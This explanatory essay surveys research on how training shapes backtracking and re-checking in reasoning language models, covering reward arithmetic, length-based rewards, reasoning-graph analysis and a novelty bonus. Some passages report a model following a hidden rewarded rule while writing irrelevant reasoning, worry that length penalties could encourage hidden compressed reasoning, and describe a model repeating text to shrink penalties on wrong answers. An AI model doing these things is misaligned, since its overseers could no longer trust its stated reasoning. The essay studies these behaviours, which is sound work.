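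These results concern the word "wait", but a model can go back without using it. Early in its training on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without comment. Kou and colleagues checked whether other openings, such as "hold on" and "let me check", had replaced "wait", and found that none had. They would still not have counted a switch to another attempt that had no such opening.

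Their comparisons are also observational, since the models differ in much besides reasoning traces. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled the data by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The pretraining data included problems of up to 20 operations in one story setting but only very simple problems in another, and the researchers varied the share of these simple problems in the data. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally.

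When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest problems in that setting. Some exposure is necessary, perhaps because the training method compares traces within a group. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them.

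The experiment measured correct solutions, not checking or backtracking, so the 1% threshold may not apply to returns. But if a similarly small share is enough to make a model return to earlier steps regularly, a company could affect the results of later reinforcement learning by adding only a few traces. Even rare returns can also occur often enough to be reinforced. At the 0.6% rate that Zhu and colleagues measured, about 9% of groups of 16 traces would contain at least one reflection.

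### What a clean test would need

The OLMo-2 checkpoints come closest to testing whether models learn to return to earlier steps from human writing, because Essential AI describes their training data as organic web text. Its researchers found that the model could often continue a return, but they did not vary the data to see which documents had taught it to do so.

A cleaner experiment would start with text archived before late 2024, when reasoning models became widespread. A cutoff before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would be safer, since older chatbots also wrote worked solutions that people posted online. Researchers would need copies of web pages saved before the cutoff, because a page's owner may have edited it after the date it shows. They would also have to leave out synthetic data at every stage of training.

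Researchers could then train two models of the same size from scratch. They would train one on documents with their checks and dead ends intact, and the other on the same documents with those passages deleted. They would also delete an equal amount of unrelated text from the first model's documents. Deleting is better than rewriting because a language model used to rewrite the documents could introduce its own patterns.

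Both models would have to solve problems about equally well, or a difference in returns might only reflect a difference in ability. The researchers would let both models work without inserting a trigger such as "Wait," and would include solutions with planted errors alongside error-free versions of the same solutions. People would label at least a sample of the returns. The test would also need many responses, because at a rate of 0.6%, 500 responses contain only about three reflections. Even finding none in 3,000 would only show that the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

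If the model trained on filtered text returned to earlier steps much less often, that would strongly support the imitation explanation. If the two models returned equally often, the habit would have to come from something other than visible examples. Training both models with the same reinforcement learning would then test the reward explanation. If the filtered model started returning to earlier steps once rewards favoured it, human examples would be helpful but not necessary.

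## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change

The clearest test of the reward explanation would be to give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same rewards. The available evidence is less direct. Some researchers compare models before and after each stage of training, and others change the reward and see how the traces change. Their results are easier to interpret if we know roughly which steps a reward strengthens.

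### Which steps a reward strengthens

Suppose a model samples four answers to a question and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. DeepSeek's formula therefore gives the right answers A = +1 each and the wrong ones A = −1 each. Training pushes every step in an answer up or down by that answer's A, so a step that occurs nᵢ times in answer i gets

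net push = Σ Aᵢ nᵢ.

| Times in each right answer | Times in each wrong answer | Net push |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 = +4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −4 |

A reward can amplify a habit linked to success while leaving in place a habit that appears in every answer, whether or not it is useful. The usefulness of such a universal habit affects training only when the model happens to leave the step out. If the step was useful, answers without it fail more often and the next update makes it more likely again, but leaving out a useless step has no such effect.

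Fine-tuning raises the probability of every step in the example traces, with no wrong answers to offset the increase, until the model writes each step about as often as the examples do. If a teacher model ends every trace with a pointless re-check, the student learns to do so too, and later reinforcement learning may put little pressure on the student to stop.

The calculation treats all contexts as alike, but a real model can learn to backtrack in one situation and not in another. Suppose half of a model's attempts begin with a false start. Attempts with a good start succeed 90% of the time. After a false start, the model backtracks half the time and then succeeds in 40% of cases. If it carries on, it always fails. Overall, 55% of attempts succeed, but only 40% of those with backtracking do, so the calculation predicts that training will make backtracking less common. A model that recognizes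 false starts would instead learn to backtrack more often after them, because that sometimes works and carrying on never does.

### Text left over from training

The sum also can't separate a step that causes success from one that merely accompanies it, which is how vestigial reasoning arises. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes an experiment in which a model played a loan officer. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants and rejecting American ones. The model learned to follow the rule without stating it and wrote irrelevant reasoning instead.

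After training, the model's decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time. When the experimenter forced it to decide immediately, they still matched 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% if the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. The post concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would be right half the time, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so some of the reasoning text may still have helped it decide.

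A second result from the same loan task fits the sum better. The experimenters tried various rules and recorded whether training made the model mention the relevant attribute more or less often. Mentions tended to increase if they had correlated with the rewarded decision before training, and to decrease if they had correlated with the opposite decision. Under the rule "approve if net income is positive", for example, a model that mentions income usually decides correctly. Under the reverse rule, a model that mentions income usually decides wrongly, and training favoured traces that ignored income or played it down.

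Re-checks could become vestigial in a similar way. Early in training, a model makes many slips, and answers that include a re-check are more often right. Once the model learns to avoid the slips, re-checks stop changing the outcome and become equally common in right and wrong answers. Training then has no net effect on how often they appear, so they can persist indefinitely. This can't be true of all re-checks, since accuracy fell when Long and colleagues suppressed them.

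A commenter on the post suggests that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial text. The post's author agrees but worries that it would also encourage models to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens. For returns, another drawback is that a length penalty does not distinguish checks that rarely matter from checks that never do, and the models trained for brevity did reduce verification by more than they shortened their traces overall.

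### Dividing by the length of the answer

The usual form of DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), divides each answer's contribution to the training update by the number of tokens in the answer. This weakens the penalty on repetition in long wrong answers.

A model might give one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, with A = −1, and a second that is identical except that the model then repeats itself for another 9,000 tokens.

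| Wrong answer | Push per token, no division | Total, no division | Push per token, divided | Total, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | −1 | −1,000 | −0.001 | −1 |
| 10,000 tokens | −1 | −10,000 | −0.0001 | −1 |

With the division, the 9,000 repeated tokens add nothing to the total penalty and cut the penalty on every other token in the answer to a tenth. Among right answers, short ones get the most reinforcement per token, so the division favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues, who counted reflection in base models, devised Dr. GRPO, a version without the division.

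### Rewards that depend on length

Developers sometimes build the same preference into the reward on purpose. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) did so in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* after a simpler reward, 1 for each right answer, had failed. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then used that reward in reinforcement learning. Both models' traces grew until many reached the 16,000-token limit, and training accuracy collapsed.

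Their replacement, the cosine reward, depends on the length L of the trace as well as on whether the answer is right:

R = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL/L_max)),

where r₀ is the reward for a trace of almost no length, r_L is the reward at the maximum length L_max, and right and wrong answers have their own values of both. A trace that hits the limit gets a separate penalty. The table works out the rewards for the settings they used in one set of runs.

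| Length of the trace | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | +2 | −10 |
| A quarter of the limit | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| Half the limit | +1.5 | −5 |
| Three-quarters of the limit | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the limit | +1 | 0 |
| At the limit | −10 | −10 |

This reward kept the length of the traces much steadier and improved accuracy. Its settings also changed how long the model went on working. Traces grew longer when a quick right answer earned 6 instead of 10, with the penalty for a quick wrong answer fixed at 10. If p is the probability of being right, answering at once gains reward on average only when

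p × reward > (1 − p) × penalty.

With a reward of 10, p has to exceed 50%, and with a reward of 6, 62.5%. Yeo and colleagues call this trained risk aversion. The term fits better here than in the star graph because this reward penalizes wrong answers. This also suggests how a reward could encourage re-checking, although they measured length, not the number of checks.

Trace length was a poor measure of reconsideration. With enough training, the model lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself. The penalties in the table encouraged this, since a wrong answer loses 10 if the trace is short and almost nothing if it nearly fills the available space. As verbatim repetition replaced more useful returns to earlier steps, the model also used the word "alternatively", which the researchers counted to measure changes of approach, less often.

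They countered this with a penalty of 0.05 on every token in any 40-token run that had already appeared in the same trace. Copying a 100-token passage word for word then reduces the reward by 5, more than a right answer adds. The penalty made traces shorter and raised scores on most tests. It discourages verbatim loops but has no effect on ordinary returns, where the model re-checks a step in new words.

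Another setting, the discount factor γ, determines how much credit early steps get. A token t places before the end of the trace gets γᵗ of the final reward. Every token gets full credit when γ = 1, but at γ = 0.99 a token 500 places before the end gets about 0.7% of the reward.

When Yeo and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.99 for the correctness reward, the model changed approach more often and abandoned any approach that didn't soon produce an answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, compared with 57.8% at γ = 1 and 50.4% before reinforcement learning. They suspect that the lower setting gives too little weight to intermediate results that become useful only much later. Since the starting model and the problems were the same, this is fairly direct evidence that a reward can make a model switch approaches more often. The extra switching was evidently inefficient, since accuracy fell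 below its level before training.

### When accuracy rises without more re-checking

Yeo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%. The base model already wrote "recheck" at times, and training did not make it do so more often. "Wait" and "alternatively" did not become noticeably more frequent either. Kou and colleagues found much the same for "wait" in nearly all their training runs.

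Response length fell and then grew again, but never exceeded the base model's original length. As it grew, the model's probabilities moved back towards the base model's. This growth could be mistaken for a model learning to think for longer, but the researchers suspect that it came from the training penalty for departing from the base model.

The result goes against the idea that reward reliably teaches models to re-check. It fits the four-answer calculation, in which a habit grows only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Yeo and colleagues offer other explanations, including the model's small size and too many short solutions in its earlier training.

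Fine-tuning the same base model on QwQ's traces raised its MATH-500 accuracy to 84.0%, and reinforcement learning after that added only 1.9 points. The choice of example traces made a large difference. Yeo and colleagues compared two sets of about 200,000 traces for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. One came from QwQ. They built the other by prompting models for separate actions, such as breaking down the problem, solving a step and reflecting on it, then joining the results.

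| Example traces | MATH-500 after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | MMLU-Pro after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled from separate actions | 48.2% | 52.4% | 18.1% | 19.2% |
| Written by QwQ | 54.1% | 59.4% | 32.0% | 34.6% |

MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, so it is less similar to the mathematics in the examples. Both sets contained reflection, but the assembled traces helped less, perhaps because scripted reflection appears even when there is nothing to reflect on. But different models wrote the two sets, so the solutions may also have differed in quality.

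### What each stage does to the reasoning graph

Keyword counts can't show whether training changes the other steps in a trace. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compares whole reasoning graphs from four kinds of model: a base model, one trained from it by reinforcement learning, one fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and one fine-tuned and then trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison was repeated with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered each problem 256 times. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from AMC 2023, an easier contest.

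Researchers counted the distinct traces each model wrote, treating traces as the same if they shared enough short strings of characters. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct wrong traces, whether it started from the base model or the fine-tuned one. It also reduced the number of distinct correct traces. Fine-tuning increased the number of distinct correct traces but left many different wrong ones.

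Higher accuracy alone explains some of this. A model that gets 200 of its 256 attempts right can produce at most 56 distinct wrong traces. But accuracy can't explain the loss of distinct right traces, because a more accurate model has more right traces that could differ. That loss is better evidence that reinforcement learning narrows what a model writes.

The narrowing may also explain a puzzle about repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

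pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Reinforcement learning raises pass@1, but the base model often catches up on pass@k when k is large. If the base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is 99.4%. If training removes the one unusual route that led to those successes, the trained model can't recover it by making more attempts.

Matsutani and colleagues built the graphs by grouping the sentences from all four models into one shared set of 2,000 nodes, using the sentences' embeddings. Minegishi and colleagues had used hidden states, which differ from model to model. Text embeddings put every model's sentences in the same space, so one can directly compare different models' visits to the same node.

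They then ranked the nodes in each graph from most to least visited. The number of visits fell roughly exponentially with rank:

visits to the node of rank R ∝ 10^(−βR).

A large β means a few nodes receive most of the visits. Reinforcement learning raised β to about 2.5 times the base model's value, while fine-tuning cut it to about a third of the base model's value. In the table, the base model's β of 0.002 is invented, and the other two values are calculated from it using those ratios.

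| Model | β | Visits fall tenfold every | Share of visits to the top 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.002 | 500 ranks | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.005 | 200 ranks | 68% |
| After fine-tuning | 0.00067 | 1,500 ranks | 15% |

The same pattern appeared in how many other nodes each node connects to and in how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. So reinforcement learning concentrated visits on fewer hubs. It changed the pattern of visits much less than fine-tuning did, which supports the view that reinforcement learning reweights steps a model already takes. Fine-tuning led the model to many steps that the base model rarely took.

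The graphs also differed in overall shape. The base model's graph consisted of separate communities with few links between them. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model produced a graph in which a few hubs connected to many outlying nodes. The fine-tuned model's graph had neither strong communities nor dominant hubs, and every part was easy to reach from any other. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning left that shape largely unchanged.

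### What the cycles in these graphs mean

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both increased the number of local cycles. Matsutani and colleagues counted patterns of four connected nodes and found that patterns without a cycle became less common and patterns with several cycles became more common. They take this as a sign of backtracking and verification. The result agrees with the higher cycle counts that Minegishi and colleagues found in distilled models, but the four-node count has a weakness that Minegishi's count did not.

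Each graph pools all of a model's traces, so it may contain cycles that no single trace followed, as in the example of the documentation and the test. The four-node patterns also ignore the direction of the moves. More cycles could mean that a model returns to earlier steps more often, or just that it takes more varied routes between the same steps.

The reinforcement-learned models' graphs were also denser, with about 10% of all possible pairs of nodes linked, compared with about 5% in the others. In a random graph, raising the density from 5% to 10% raises the share of connected four-node patterns that contain a cycle from about 5% to about 10%. The higher density could therefore explain part of the increase after reinforcement learning. It is a less convincing explanation for the fine-tuned models, whose graphs were about as dense as the base model's.

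The patterns also say little about ability. All the trained models had similar shares of each pattern, yet their accuracy differed widely.

### How far the comparison can go

Matsutani and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,000 and 3,000 nodes, another embedding model and another distance measure, and β changed in the same directions each time. The original comparison covered only mathematics. A revised version also tests the 7-billion-parameter models on short Python programming problems and finds consistent results. Agents that use tools over many steps might still behave differently.

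The training data are a bigger problem, because the researchers compared finished models from several teams. The fine-tuned models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, while the reinforcement-learned ones were trained on other teams' question sets. The spreading effect may therefore come from R1's traces rather than from fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning on traces from a teacher that always solved problems the same way would presumably narrow a model's graph.

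The smaller base and reinforcement-learned models were also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the fine-tuned ones had 16,000. A trace can't visit more nodes than it has sentences, so greater length alone tends to flatten the curve. The fine-tuned models' longer traces also supplied more of the sentences used to place the shared nodes, which would divide those models' reasoning more finely and give them more nodes to visit. The comparison between the base model and its reinforcement-learned version is fairer, since both had the same limit. Liu and colleagues trained the two smaller reinforcement-learned models with Dr. GRPO, so the division by length did not affect them either.

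### Training on puzzles and testing on mathematics

Comparing successive stages of a single model avoids most of these problems. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model that already followed instructions and trained it further on logic puzzles only, such as Bridges, in which the player connects islands so that each has the right number of bridges. They then tested the model on hard mathematics, so any change there had to carry over from the puzzles.

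They fine-tuned the model on DeepSeek's traces, keeping only those with a correct solution to the puzzle. They then trained two versions of the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, one with a standard reward and one with an added bonus for novelty. A small language model labelled each passage of a trace as one of nine kinds of step, including "backtrack" and "hypothesize" (making a tentative claim). The next table shows the results on the 100 problems of OlymMATH-Hard, an olympiad-level benchmark, with 32 attempts at each problem. The counts are averages per trace.

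| | Starting model | After fine-tuning | Standard reward | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesize | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| Backtrack | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Check, compute, check in a row | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Longest run of setup, computing and checking | 1.39 | 3.17 | 6.63 | 4.14 |
| Right on a single attempt | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Solved at least once in 32 attempts | 16% | 23% | 29% | 36% |

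The classifier detected hardly any structure in the starting model's traces. After fine-tuning on puzzles, the model hypothesized, checked and sometimes backtracked on mathematics as well. It may not have learned these behaviors from scratch. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3's base model often wrote "wait", so training to follow instructions may have suppressed a habit that the puzzle traces then brought back.

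On the puzzles themselves, the student backtracked more than its teacher. Backtracking made up 3.2% of the labelled steps in DeepSeek's traces and 11.3% in the student's, and hypothesizing rose from 4.6% to 11.0%. The imperfect-learning explanation predicts this, and Pipis and colleagues found the same pattern in distilled students that loop. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the student was working on different puzzles. The researchers had also trained it only on the teacher's successes, while its own traces include failures, which probably contain more backtracking.

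### Why reward removed backtracking

Reinforcement learning with the standard reward then increased one kind of reconsideration, checking, and reduced another, backtracking. The model built much longer chains of computing and checking, while backtracking on the mathematics problems fell by 80% and hypothesizing by 70%. On the training puzzles, backtracking and hypothesizing fell by 95–98% as the model got better at solving them. Its single-attempt accuracy on Bridges, for instance, rose from 28.0% to 79.5%. Checking also rose and backtracking fell on two easier mathematics benchmarks.

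Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model usually picked a good approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives seldom changed the outcome, and the model earned more reward by carrying its approach through. Fewer false starts would mean fewer occasions to backtrack, but this can't explain the drop on OlymMATH-Hard, where the model failed in 97% of its attempts and must have made many false starts.

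The model seems to have learned to backtrack less in general, not just where backtracking was pointless. The four-answer calculation gives this result when it treats all contexts alike, because attempts that run into trouble contain more backtracking and fail more often. The standard reward can therefore discourage helpful backtracking along with the trouble that prompts it. This is an inference, because the researchers did not measure how often backtracking appeared in right and wrong answers during training.

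The fall in backtracking also limits what vestigial reasoning can explain. Useless text can survive reinforcement learning if it is equally common in right and wrong answers, but here training removed nearly all backtracking within 20 updates.

### Rewarding unusual solutions

The novelty bonus was an attempt to keep backtracking alive. For each right answer, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model computes how improbable each token was. The novelty score is the average over the 100 most surprising tokens:

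s = (1/100) Σ −log p(token).

An average over the whole trace would hardly vary, because most of its roughly 25,000 tokens are predictable. The software then compares each score with those of the other right answers to the same puzzle:

bonus = 0.1 × (s − mean) / standard deviation,

with the fraction limited to between −2 and 2. If two right answers have scores of 3 and 5, the first loses 0.1 of its reward and the second gains 0.1. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the model can't earn it by writing strange text that leads nowhere.

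With the bonus, backtracking on the mathematics problems returned to the level it had after fine-tuning, and hypothesizing recovered to about 60% of its earlier level. Nothing else about the training differed, so this is good evidence that the reward determines whether a model keeps a habit it already has. The bonus favoured correct answers that the fine-tuned model would rarely have written, and some of those presumably included a change of direction, although the bonus was not defined in terms of backtracking.

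It is much less certain that the restored backtracking improved the results. The version with the novelty bonus solved 36 of the 100 problems at least once, compared with 29 for the standard version. It solved 16 problems that the standard version didn't, and the standard version solved 9 that it didn't. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The researchers also reported the novelty version at the point in training where its mathematics results peaked. At that point, its accuracy on Bridges was 46.0%, compared with 79.5% for the standard version, although it did better on two of the other three puzzles.

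For the 16 problems that only the novelty version solved, Maniparambil and colleagues looked for sequences of steps typical of recovery. These sequences appeared in 11 of the novelty version's 512 attempts and in none of the standard version's. They were more common in successful attempts (3 of 24) than in failed ones (8 of 488). But the other 21 successful attempts contained none, so most of the additional solutions must have come from something else, such as a better choice of approach at the start.
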